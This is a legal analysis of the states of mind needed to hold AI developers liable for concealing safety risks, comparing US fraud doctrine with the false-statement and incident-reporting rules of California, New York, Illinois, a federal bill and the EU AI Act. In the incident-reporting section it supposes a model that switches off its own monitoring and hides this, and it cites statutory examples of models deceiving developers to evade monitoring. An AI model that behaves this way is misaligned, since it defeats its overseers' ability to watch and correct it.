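# The state of mind required to hold a company liable for concealing AI safety risks

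## What concealment is and which states of mind the law distinguishes

In law, concealment is conduct that keeps someone from learning an important fact. A company that conceals a danger in its products may have to compensate the people it misled, pay a civil penalty or answer a criminal charge. Whether it faces any of these consequences, and which ones, often depends on what it knew, believed or wanted at the time. Lawyers use the term "mental element" for the state of mind that a claimant or prosecutor must prove. In American fraud cases the usual term is *scienter*, which covers an intent to deceive and, in most courts, some forms of recklessness.

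AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user build a weapon, and publish summaries of the results. They usually keep the full record private, and it is often ambiguous. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, notes that a generative model may answer the same request differently each time and may show abilities its developers did not expect. This unpredictability arguably protects developers when a prosecutor must prove they acted knowingly.

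A hypothetical case makes the legal distinctions easier to follow. A developer's testers ask a new model for dangerous help in 200 trials, and the model gives it in 6 (3 percent). Two of the five people who review the results think the model has crossed the risk threshold in the company's own safety policy, and three disagree. The company then publishes a report saying that testing found "no meaningful risk". These facts don't establish who chose that phrase or how much that person knew about the six answers and the reviewers' disagreement.

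### The forms concealment takes

The most obvious form of concealment is a false statement. If the report had stated that no trial produced dangerous help, any reader with the test logs could have shown that this was false.

A half-truth is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out. "Three reviewers found the model below our risk threshold" would be one if other reviewers had found it above the threshold. Whether a law covers half-truths depends on its wording, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) shows. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank and later another $109,000. When a loan servicer billed him for the total plus interest, he disputed the figure, saying he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that prohibits knowingly making "any false statement" to influence a federal agency's handling of a loan. The Court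 held unanimously that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true. One example from the argument was a surgeon who tells a patient that he has done a hundred of these operations, when 99 of the patients died. The Court did not acquit Thompson, but sent the case back for a decision on whether his statement was false in context. Thompson conceded that it would have been false as an answer to the question "did you borrow $269,000?"

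A pure omission is silence that does not make any statement misleading. In the invented case, the developer would commit one by publishing nothing about the tests. SCOTUSblog repeats Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

The last form is active hiding, such as deleting the logs of the six trials. In a Maryland case, house buyers alleged that someone had removed the traces of a cemetery from the land before its sale. The trial judge dismissed their claim because he found no duty towards them. The appeal court held that, if the allegations were true, the duty not to hide the cemetery extended even to people who bought from the first purchasers.

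"No meaningful risk" is hard to place among these forms because "meaningful" expresses a judgement. A court might find the phrase false, treat it as a half-truth because readers would assume the reviewers agreed, or accept it as a fair summary of a 3 percent result.

In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2024), the California Supreme Court treated concealment and lying as equally blameworthy. The case concerned a lawyer's allegation that Uber hid from him its plan to launch in Buenos Aires. Claims of concealment and lying differ in what the claimant must establish first.

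### When silence is wrongful

Silence, unlike a lie, is wrongful only if the law required the party to speak, so a court must find a duty to disclose before it considers the silent party's state of mind. Under the traditional rule, nondisclosure alone created no liability. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (Massachusetts, 1942), a buyer alleged that the bank had sold him a house it knew was infested with termites, and the court dismissed the claim under that rule.

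Modern law has more exceptions. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1901. Concealment* (2025), a model instruction for juries, covers four situations:

- The parties have a relationship of trust, such as a business partnership, and one intentionally withholds facts from the other.
- The defendant discloses some facts but intentionally withholds others, which makes the disclosure deceptive.
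- The defendant alone knows the facts, and the claimant could not have discovered them.
- The defendant prevents the claimant from discovering the facts.

Outside relationships of trust, California courts also look for some transaction between the parties, such as a sale or a job offer. A customer who licensed the model could therefore argue that only the developer knew about the six answers. A member of the public who never dealt with the company would have much more trouble. Statutes can also impose a duty directly, and several new laws on frontier AI do.

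The notes to the instruction include a limit from *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017). A jury had found a medical device maker's warnings inadequate, given what it knew about the risk of injury. The appeal court refused to treat those warnings as half-truths that triggered a duty to disclose, because then every inadequate product warning could become a fraud claim. A developer whose warning is merely too weak may therefore face product liability without having committed fraud.

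Silence is not always fraud, even when a company has a clear duty to speak. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued a company with fuel-storage terminals after its share price fell 41 percent on news of a drop in storage contracts. They complained that the company had never discussed a coming international cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, and relied on a regulation that obliges companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their business. The Court held that breaching this duty does not by itself support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against misleading investors. The omission must also make a statement misleading. Investors can sue over pure silence under section 11 of the Securities Act if the omission is from a registration statement (the document a company files before selling securities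 to the public). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, can also enforce the disclosure duty.

Some scholars think the securities cases are mistaken. Langevoort (2025) traces the requirement of a prior duty to *Chiarella v. United States*, an insider-trading case, and objects that the Court later extended it to corporate disclosure in a footnote to *Basic v. Levinson* that was not part of the holding. Azmat (2025), in *Doing Things With Half-Truths*, accepts that contract and tort law contain no freestanding duty to disclose, but argues that securities law identifies half-truths too mechanically compared with the older, more flexible common law. The dispute matters in practice because *Macquarie* did not settle what counts as a half-truth, which Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Clarifies that Pure Omissions Under Item 303 of Reg. S-K Are Not Actionable* lists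 among the questions the Court expressly left open. A developer that publishes a long safety report makes many statements, and a claimant could argue that an omission made any of them misleading.

### Materiality

Most of these rules apply only to material facts, meaning facts important enough to affect the decision of the reasonable person the rule protects. Who that person is depends on the rule. A clinic that uses the model to draft appointment letters might not care about six dangerous answers in 200, while an investor might care a lot about the two dissenting votes if crossing the threshold would require the company to delay a release. California's jury instruction also requires the actual claimant to show that he or she reasonably would have behaved differently with the missing information.

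Materiality does not depend on the speaker's opinion. A company may sincerely think a result is trivial and be wrong, but its sincerity could still defeat a claim that it meant to deceive. Not every statute requires materiality. The one in *Thompson* does not, because Congress left the word out.

### The scale of mental states

American criminal law once used many terms for guilty states of mind. A federal commission counted 78 in the main criminal title of the US Code alone, according to *Mens Rea*, a report for Congress (Foster, 2021). The Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962, reduced them to five levels. Congress never adopted these across federal law, but many states did, and both federal and state courts use them as a guide. The table below applies the five levels to a man who tells a buyer that his used car has sound brakes when they are failing.

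| Mental element | Meaning | The seller's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting the result | He wants the buyer to believe him and pay more |
| Knowledge | Being aware that a fact is true, or that a result is practically certain | He is aware that the brakes are failing, whether or not he cares what she believes |
| Recklessness | Going ahead despite a serious risk | He has heard grinding, thinks the brakes may be failing, and vouches for them without checking |
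| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take | The noise never struck him as a problem, though a careful seller would have had it checked |
| Strict liability | No state of mind or lack of care needed | A competent garage passed the brakes by mistake, and he is liable because his statement was untrue |

Courts do not always separate the top two levels, and they disagree about whether recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk. Many also treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Wilful blindness means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

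Dishonesty, which matters most in English law, is a separate test and has no fixed place on this scale. The court first establishes what the person actually knew or believed, then decides whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. If the seller knows about the brakes and turns up the radio during the test drive so that the buyer won't hear them, it is no defence that everyone in the trade does the same.

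A lower mental element makes cases easier to prove, but it can also deter lawful speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening Facebook messages, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that requiring proof of a guilty mind reassures honest speakers but lets some guilty ones escape liability because the state cannot prove what they thought. The Court chose recklessness as the standard for threats.

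### What the state of mind is about

The scale describes a person's state of mind about something, but doesn't specify what that something is. Arguments about concealment often fail to distinguish between knowing of a risk, knowing that a statement about it was false, and intending to deceive someone.

The Model Penal Code divides an offence into conduct, surrounding circumstances and results, each of which can require its own state of mind. For a false safety report, publishing the words is the conduct, their falsity is a circumstance, and a reader being deceived is a result. California fraud law makes a similar distinction. Under *Rattagan*, a claimant must prove both that the defendant knew the statement was false and that the defendant intended to induce reliance on it.

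In the invented case, a person can have one of these states of mind without the others. The testers who saw the six answers know that a risk exists, but they may never have read the report. The report's author may know about all six answers and still honestly believe that 3 percent is not a meaningful risk, and so know of the risk without knowing that the statement is false. Another author might think the phrase untrue but let it through to meet a deadline, without wanting to deceive anyone, though a jury might well infer an intent to deceive from the author's knowledge that the phrase was untrue.

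For some charges, the required state of mind concerns only the risk. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide, which did not depend on any false statement. Their theory, as Just Security describes it, was that executives knew of the design flaw and consciously disregarded the danger to save money. The jury acquitted, so even a charge of disregarding a known danger can be hard to prove.

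A company can also learn that an assurance is false only after giving it. In *Rattagan*, the California Supreme Court revisited an earlier case about Dana, a manufacturer that had supplied helicopter clutches with certificates falsely stating that they met the specification. Dana knew the certificates were false, but the court added that it could have been liable even if it had learned of the defect only after delivery, provided it understood the danger, knew that its customer did not, and kept vouching for the parts. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes an honest report could become liable if later tests contradict the report and the developer keeps repeating the original assurance to customers.

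### How certain the court must be

The law uses three standards for proving the mental element. The ordinary civil standard is the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, and it requires the claimant to show that a fact is more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) confirms it as the default in American civil cases. Clear and convincing evidence is a more demanding standard, which the Judicial Council of California explains to jurors as proof that a fact is "highly probable". Courts apply it in limited circumstances, such as when a statute requires it (National Law Review). Criminal prosecutors must prove every element, including the mental one, beyond reasonable doubt.

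One lawsuit can involve two of these standards. A plaintiff in California who proves fraud on the balance of probabilities can recover compensation, but needs clear and convincing evidence of fraud for punitive damages.

### How the invented case could come out

If a customer sues the developer and must prove intent to deceive, these facts alone are probably not enough. The author may have agreed with the majority in the three-to-two split and thought "no meaningful risk" a fair description. An internal message asking colleagues to leave out the six answers because they would alarm customers would be evidence of intent. A claimant who has to prove only that the author knew the statement was false does not need to show a motive, but still needs evidence that the author did not believe it.

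Recklessness is much easier to argue. An author who knew that two of five reviewers thought the threshold had been crossed had reason to think the phrase might be wrong, but published it without qualification. If nobody told the author about the two votes, negligence is the more natural claim, because a careful developer would have passed them on. According to the treatise section *§ 6.1.4 Negligent Nondisclosure*, someone with a duty to speak can be liable for carelessness in gathering the information needed to speak accurately.

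Under strict liability the author's beliefs are irrelevant, and the parties would argue only about whether the phrase was false or misleading after 6 dangerous answers in 200. Some of the new frontier AI laws fall in between, excusing false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An English court applying the dishonesty test would consider what the author actually thought of the six answers. An author who thought them trivial would probably avoid liability, while one who expected them to alarm readers, and chose the words to prevent that, probably would not.

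A criminal charge that required the author to have known the report was false would be the hardest to prove. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the author did not believe the report, and the defence could call three reviewers who had reached the same view from the same results.

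## The rules on false statements in frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois prohibit AI developers from misleading people about the most serious dangers of their models, and a bill in Congress would set a national rule. These laws apply to frontier developers, organisations that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. None of the three states has to prove that the developer knew its statement was false, but each law excuses statements that were both honest and reasonable.

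### What California prohibits

California legislated first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers, whose corporate groups had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and must not materially misstate how well they are following it.

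The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the rule considerably. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company that lies about whether its chatbot encourages self-harm does not breach this clause, though it may breach other laws.

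The ban is otherwise broad. It applies beyond official documents, so a statement in an interview or a social media post could breach it. Unlike the loan statute in *Thompson*, it covers "misleading" as well as "false" statements, and so includes half-truths.

SB 53 also prevents large developers from staying silent. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Readers are less likely to be misled when they can see that something is missing and why.

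Under SB 53, the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones are also banned from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no penalty if they do.

### What the good-faith exception excuses

The ban on false statements does not itself require any particular state of mind. State of mind matters because the ban has an exception for any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions to qualify.

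Suppose a safety manager writes that a model cannot help anyone design a pathogen, and she believes it. Her only evidence is a test in which the model refused every request, and colleagues have warned her that users often get around refusals by rewording their requests. If the statement turns out to be false, a court could easily find that it was also unreasonable, and her company would then have broken the law despite her good faith. A fraud claim that required knowledge of falsity would probably fail on the same facts.

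The same false statement would probably be excused if her team had tried thousands of rewordings and brought in outside biologists, and someone had found a new way around the refusals a month later.

For honest speakers, the standard is close to negligence, except that nobody needs to have been hurt. A dishonest speaker is not protected just because the statement was plausible. An executive who privately thinks a model is dangerous and publicly denies it lacks good faith, even if most experts would have agreed with his denial. He still breaches the ban only if the statement was materially false or misleading, so he does not breach it by saying something true that he believed was false.

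The word "reasonable" describes the statement, not the investigation behind it. A developer that had done little testing might therefore argue that its claim was reasonable given the little it knew. The state could reply that the lack of testing was one of the circumstances. The state's reading seems stronger to me on the text as a whole, because the legislature's findings refer to developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and the act directs courts to construe it liberally.

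### Who has to prove the exception

SB 53 has no rule on who must prove good faith and reasonableness, so the question is left to general law and remains unsettled. The act does allocate the burden of proof in its provisions on retaliation against whistleblowers.

General law probably puts the burden of proving this exception on the developer. Section 500 of California's Evidence Code makes each party prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence, and the exception looks like a defence because it is in a separate paragraph from the ban. Similarly, under federal law, the employer in *E.M.D. Sales* had to prove that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay. A practical reason to put the burden on the developer is that it holds the test logs and internal messages that would show what its staff believed.

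A developer could argue that a penalty for false statements punishes speech, so the state should have to prove fault. It could cite *Counterman*, but that case concerned threats, and a court might not apply its rule to a company's claims about its products.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If the person who wrote a false statement has left the company and nobody kept the drafts, a court may not be able to tell whether that person believed it. The side with the burden then loses on that point.

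### Breaches that good faith does not excuse

SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. It does not apply when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, report an incident or follow its own framework, which the law penalises separately. A large developer that promises a test in its framework and forgets to run it has therefore broken the law. Its later statement that it ran every test might still be excused if the person who wrote it had good reason to believe it.

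An Attorney General who doubts that he can defeat a claim of good faith may therefore prefer to allege a breach of the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged such a breach in a February 2026 complaint, which said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. They disagreed mainly about what the framework required, which a court could decide without finding out what anyone at OpenAI believed. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so the group could not bring a case under it.

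### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first signed in December 2025, barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about their safety documents. An amendment replaced that text in March 2026. The new version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the knowledge requirement and uses California's wording for both the ban and the exception.

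Under the original text, the safety manager in the pathogen example would have violated the law only if the state could prove she knew her claim was false. To avoid liability under the amended text, her company must also have been reasonable. The amendment also extended the ban to any statement about catastrophic risk, whether or not it concerns a safety document. Although it made violations easier to prove, it cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

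As in California, New York's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Private parties cannot sue under the New York act, but they keep their rights under other laws, so a customer who says a false safety claim deceived him can still sue for fraud.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of frontier models and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are again exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the penalties are the same as New York's, that the attorney general enforces the act, and that there is no private right to sue.

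From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors each year to check their compliance with the law. A developer that has read an auditor's criticism of its safety process would find it hard to show that a later statement ignoring the criticism was reasonable.

Developers must also file basic information such as ownership details and contacts. Greenberg Traurig describes an Illinois penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in these filings. New York likewise penalises false information in a filing, without mentioning whether the developer knew it was false. Strict liability is less harsh here than it would be for a risk assessment, since a company can easily check these details.

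The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, so only California could have enforced its law so far.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that the chamber has not voted on, brings back the knowledge requirement. In the report it publishes with a new model, a frontier developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject the report must cover (section 4(e)). The clause exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

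The good-faith exemption seems to add little, because only someone who knows that a statement is inaccurate can breach the clause, and such a person will rarely be making the statement in good faith. There are at least three ways to give the exemption some effect.

On one reading, "knowingly" requires only that a developer know it is making the statement, not that the statement is inaccurate. The exemption would then protect honest mistakes, and the federal rule would closely resemble the state ones. This reading is possible but strained. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), an identity theft case, the Supreme Court applied "knowingly" to the later parts of the offence too, as it normally does with criminal statutes. Courts may be less strict about this when the penalty is civil.

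The exemption could also cover deliberate simplification. A developer might knowingly make a slightly inaccurate statement by rounding a figure, or by describing a weapons test vaguely to avoid helping anyone repeat it. Section 4(e) does not require an inaccuracy to be material, and the required subjects include details as minor as the languages a model supports, so without an exemption a harmless approximation could be a violation.

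A court might also treat a company as knowing that a figure is wrong if one of its engineers knows, even if the report's author does not. The exemption could still protect the company if the author was honest and had good reason to trust the figure.

Section 4(e) is narrower than the state bans in that it covers only the report, but its penalties are harsher. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. If leaving a false report online is a continuing violation, 30 days could cost a developer up to $30 million. The penalty also applies to every frontier developer, not just the large ones.

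Section 5 has a stricter rule for a different document, the post-assessment report. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed outside verifier to assess whether they are controlling catastrophic risk adequately. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the government a report summarising the key findings, including any significant concerns the verifier raised. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report can cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The clause has no knowledge requirement and no good-faith exception.

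The same section bars verifiers from "knowingly" making material misrepresentations or omissions, but its rule for developers leaves that word out. American courts usually presume that such an omission is deliberate. The natural reading is therefore that developers are strictly liable, though a court might still hold that "misrepresentation" implies some fault. One reason for the difference may be that a developer summarising someone else's findings can check its summary against the original.

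The bill would also require a higher state of mind for criminal liability when a company disobeys a government order. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Any breach of such an order would carry a civil penalty, and a wilful breach would be a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors.

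These clauses may change. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and its other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as risk transparency, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). No new bill text had followed by the end of that month.

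Under the original version, a federal rule that requires knowledge might have displaced state rules that do not. States could argue under the new outline that their rules are more protective because they also cover careless statements.

### The European approach

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can be fined for negligence. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules for such models or gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

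Article 99 covers other companies under the Act, such as makers of high-risk AI systems, and leaves the fines to national authorities. A company that gives those authorities misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. The clause does not require intent or negligence, but the authority considers both when it sets the amount.

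Both information rules protect only regulators, so they don't cover a misleading blog post written for the public. A misleading answer to the Commission, however, could lead to a fine even if the employee who wrote it believed it was true.

| Law | Prohibited statement | Mental element | Exception | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading, about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework | None stated | Good faith and reasonable | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
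| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | False or materially misleading, in or about safety documents | Knowledge | None | State Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | None stated | Good faith and reasonable | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | None stated | Good faith and reasonable | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
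| FRONTIER bill, section 4(e) | Inaccurate, or conveying a false impression, in the report on a new model | Knowledge | Good faith and reasonable | US Attorney General and participating states | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER bill, section 5 | Material misrepresentation or omission in a post-assessment report | None stated | None | US Attorney General and participating states | $1 million per violation per day |
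| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the Commission on request | Intent or negligence | None | European Commission | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to national authorities on request | None stated, but it affects the amount | None | National authorities | 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million |

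### When the deadline for reporting an incident starts

A developer can also conceal a danger by reporting it late. The frontier laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. What the developer knew partly determines when each reporting deadline starts to run.

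In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but the act does not define "discovering." In Illinois, the developer has 72 hours after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER bill uses the same test.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday an engineer finds logs showing that a model in everyday use has switched off its own monitoring and hidden this. The logs would convince any competent reader that this was a critical safety incident. The company refers the matter to a committee, which meets on Friday and concludes that it was. Under the "reasonable belief" test, the report was due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the committee met. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on Friday and so had 15 days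 from then, while the state would argue that the 15 days began on Monday.

The "reasonable belief" test requires that the developer actually learned certain facts and that those facts were enough to convince a reasonable person. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, but it might do so by never reading its logs, unless a court treats that as wilful blindness.

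Under New York's act, the reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If a developer claimed that it could choose the later date, a court would probably still apply whichever came first. Otherwise, any developer could extend the deadline by postponing its determination, which would leave the "reasonable belief" test with almost no purpose.

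If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California, New York and the federal bill all require a report to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The deadline starts when the developer "discovers" the danger. In New York and under the bill, this trigger is vaguer than the one for less urgent reports.

### The invented case under these laws

The company would not have to report the six dangerous answers in 200 trials as a critical safety incident under the California, New York or federal texts, because they occurred during testing, nobody was harmed, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. However, the published phrase "no meaningful risk" could expose the company to liability if it is a large frontier developer and the testers were asking for help with a biological weapon.

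Much depends on what the six answers contained. All these laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If the model only repeated such information, "no meaningful risk" may be accurate, which would end the case. If it gave expert-level help, the state has a good argument that the phrase was misleading, because a reader would want to know about the two dissenting votes. The developer could reply that the split was not material, and SB 53 does not specify whose decisions count in judging materiality.

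The developer would then turn to the good-faith exception. Good faith should not be hard to show if the author sincerely agreed with the majority, but reasonableness is more contestable. Three qualified people had looked at the results and reached the same conclusion, which helps the developer considerably. But the author could have disclosed the disagreement in a single sentence, and the developer's position would be much worse if its own policy required further testing whenever one reviewer objected.

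If nobody had told the writer about the two votes, the writer's good faith would be even clearer. But the company made the statement, and a court could find it unreasonable for a developer to publish a safety conclusion without making sure the writer had seen the dissent.

New York's original wording would have given the company a much better chance, because the state would have had to prove that the company knew its statement was false. Section 4(e) of the federal bill would also be difficult to use. But an author who believed the risk was small might still have knowingly conveyed a false impression if they knew readers would assume the reviewers were unanimous.

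The state may not need to prove that anything was misleading. California and New York require a summary of the results of the company's risk assessments, and a conclusion that leaves out the six answers is arguably not a summary. If so, the company failed to publish a compliant document, and its honesty is no defence. Honesty is also no defence if the two dissenting reviewers were right about the threshold and the company released the model without safeguards that its framework required above that level.

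Now suppose the developer is large enough to need an outside verifier under the federal bill, and the verifier lists the reviewers' disagreement as a significant concern. If an employee accidentally leaves that concern out of the post-assessment report, the company could owe up to $1 million a day under the bill as written. In Europe, if the Commission formally requested the test results and the company replied only "no meaningful risk", the answer would be incomplete, and the Commission could fine the company even if it had only been careless.

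## Knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness in US fraud law

Only governments can enforce the frontier laws. Investors and customers who lose money because a developer hid a danger must sue under general fraud law, where they usually have to prove a more culpable state of mind. People who buy shares in a public offering have an easier case to make, and several AI developers have gone public or plan to.

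### Intent and carelessness

Rule 10b-5, the investor-protection rule at issue in *Macquarie*, does not mention state of mind, so the Supreme Court had to decide which state of mind it requires. It did so in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to invest in high-yield accounts that did not exist, and kept the money. He forbade anyone else to open his mail, so his colleagues never saw the customers' letters. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a careful auditor would have noticed the mail rule and investigated. They accused the firm of negligence and said outright that they were not alleging fraud.

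The Court rejected the claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued Rule 10b-5 under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and could not make the rule broader than the statute. Section 10(b) covers any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", which the Court read as describing deliberate misconduct. An investor who shows only that a careful developer would have noticed dangerous test results therefore loses under Rule 10b-5.

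The SEC faces the same limit when it enforces the rule, but it can also use other provisions, as the Supreme Court explained in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Peter Aaron supervised brokers who promoted a lawn-care company's shares by falsely telling customers that it would soon sell a new type of small car. The company's lawyer told Aaron that the claims were untrue, but Aaron did not stop the brokers. The Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b) and under section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act, which prohibits schemes "to defraud". Section 17(a)(2), however, prohibits obtaining money through an untrue statement, and section 17(a)(3) prohibits practices that "operate" as a fraud on the buyer. Neither phrase refers to what the seller intended, so negligence is enough for both. Section 17(a) applies only to offers and sales of securities, and most courts do not let private investors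 sue under it.

The SEC's case against Delphia, an investment adviser, shows how the choice of charge affects what state of mind the agency must prove. The SEC found that Delphia had advertised that it fed its clients' personal data into AI models that chose investments, when it had no such system. In March 2024 Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The charges included section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, which requires only negligence. According to the SEC, Delphia had told SEC examiners in 2021 that it was not using client data in this way, but later told the public again that it was. The agency might therefore have been able to prove knowledge, but section 206(2) didn't require it.

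Nate was a start-up whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases without human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. They allege that he raised more than $40 million from investors while the true automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. They also allege that he told staff to keep the rate secret. If they can prove it, that instruction would be strong evidence of intent, because it suggests he knew investors would care. Nate never listed its shares, but the securities fraud rules apply to private sales too.

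### Wilful blindness

A company might try to avoid guilty knowledge by making sure it never learns the most damaging facts. The Supreme Court considered this tactic in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then asked an American patent lawyer whether its design was free to use, without telling him it was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent. To win, SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was causing others to infringe a patent.

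The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as a form of knowledge. The Supreme Court thought this too weak, because someone could meet the test without trying to avoid the truth. It required instead that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha lost even under this stricter test. Its president knew about American patents and had chosen to copy a fryer sold abroad, which would not carry an American patent marking. The Court could see no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge later.

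The Court equated wilful blindness with knowledge, reasoning that a person who knows enough to avoid proof of a fact in effect knows that fact. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, disagreed on this point alone, according to the law firm Day Pitney. He argued that believing something is probably true is not the same as knowing it, and that Congress should decide whether to punish both.

Much ignorance falls outside the two conditions. A developer that never tests whether its model can help with nerve agents is not wilfully blind if nobody there suspects that it can. It may be negligent, or reckless if it knew of a serious risk. The developer may be wilfully blind if early answers alarm its head of safety and she cancels the remaining tests so that there will be no result to report. A claimant would need evidence of her motive, because she could have cancelled them for an innocent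 reason, such as budget cuts.

### Reasonable readings and actual beliefs

Words like "meaningful" and "safe" have no exact meaning, so a company's lawyers can often find a reading that makes its statement true. Whether this helps the company depends on whether the court considers what a reasonable person could have thought or what the company actually thought.

*Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007) concerned a federal statute that required insurers to notify customers when a credit report led to an "increase" in their premium, and allowed extra damages for wilful violations. Safeco believed that a first-time customer could not suffer an increase because they had paid no earlier premium. The Supreme Court held that a reckless violation counts as wilful. It also held that Safeco had misread the statute, but not recklessly, because the text was unclear and neither the appeal courts nor the regulator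 had given guidance. The Court added in a footnote that evidence of bad faith does not make a violation wilful if the company's reading of the statute is objectively reasonable.

The Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who "knowingly" submit false claims for government money. Medicare and Medicaid asked pharmacies for their "usual and customary" drug prices. Goodwin's *The Supreme Court Holds that the False Claims Act's Scienter Element Turns* (2023) recounts that two chains allegedly reported their full retail prices rather than the discounted prices they regularly charged. The appeal court applied *Safeco* and ruled for the pharmacies, because an objectively reasonable person might have read "usual and customary" the way the pharmacies said they did.

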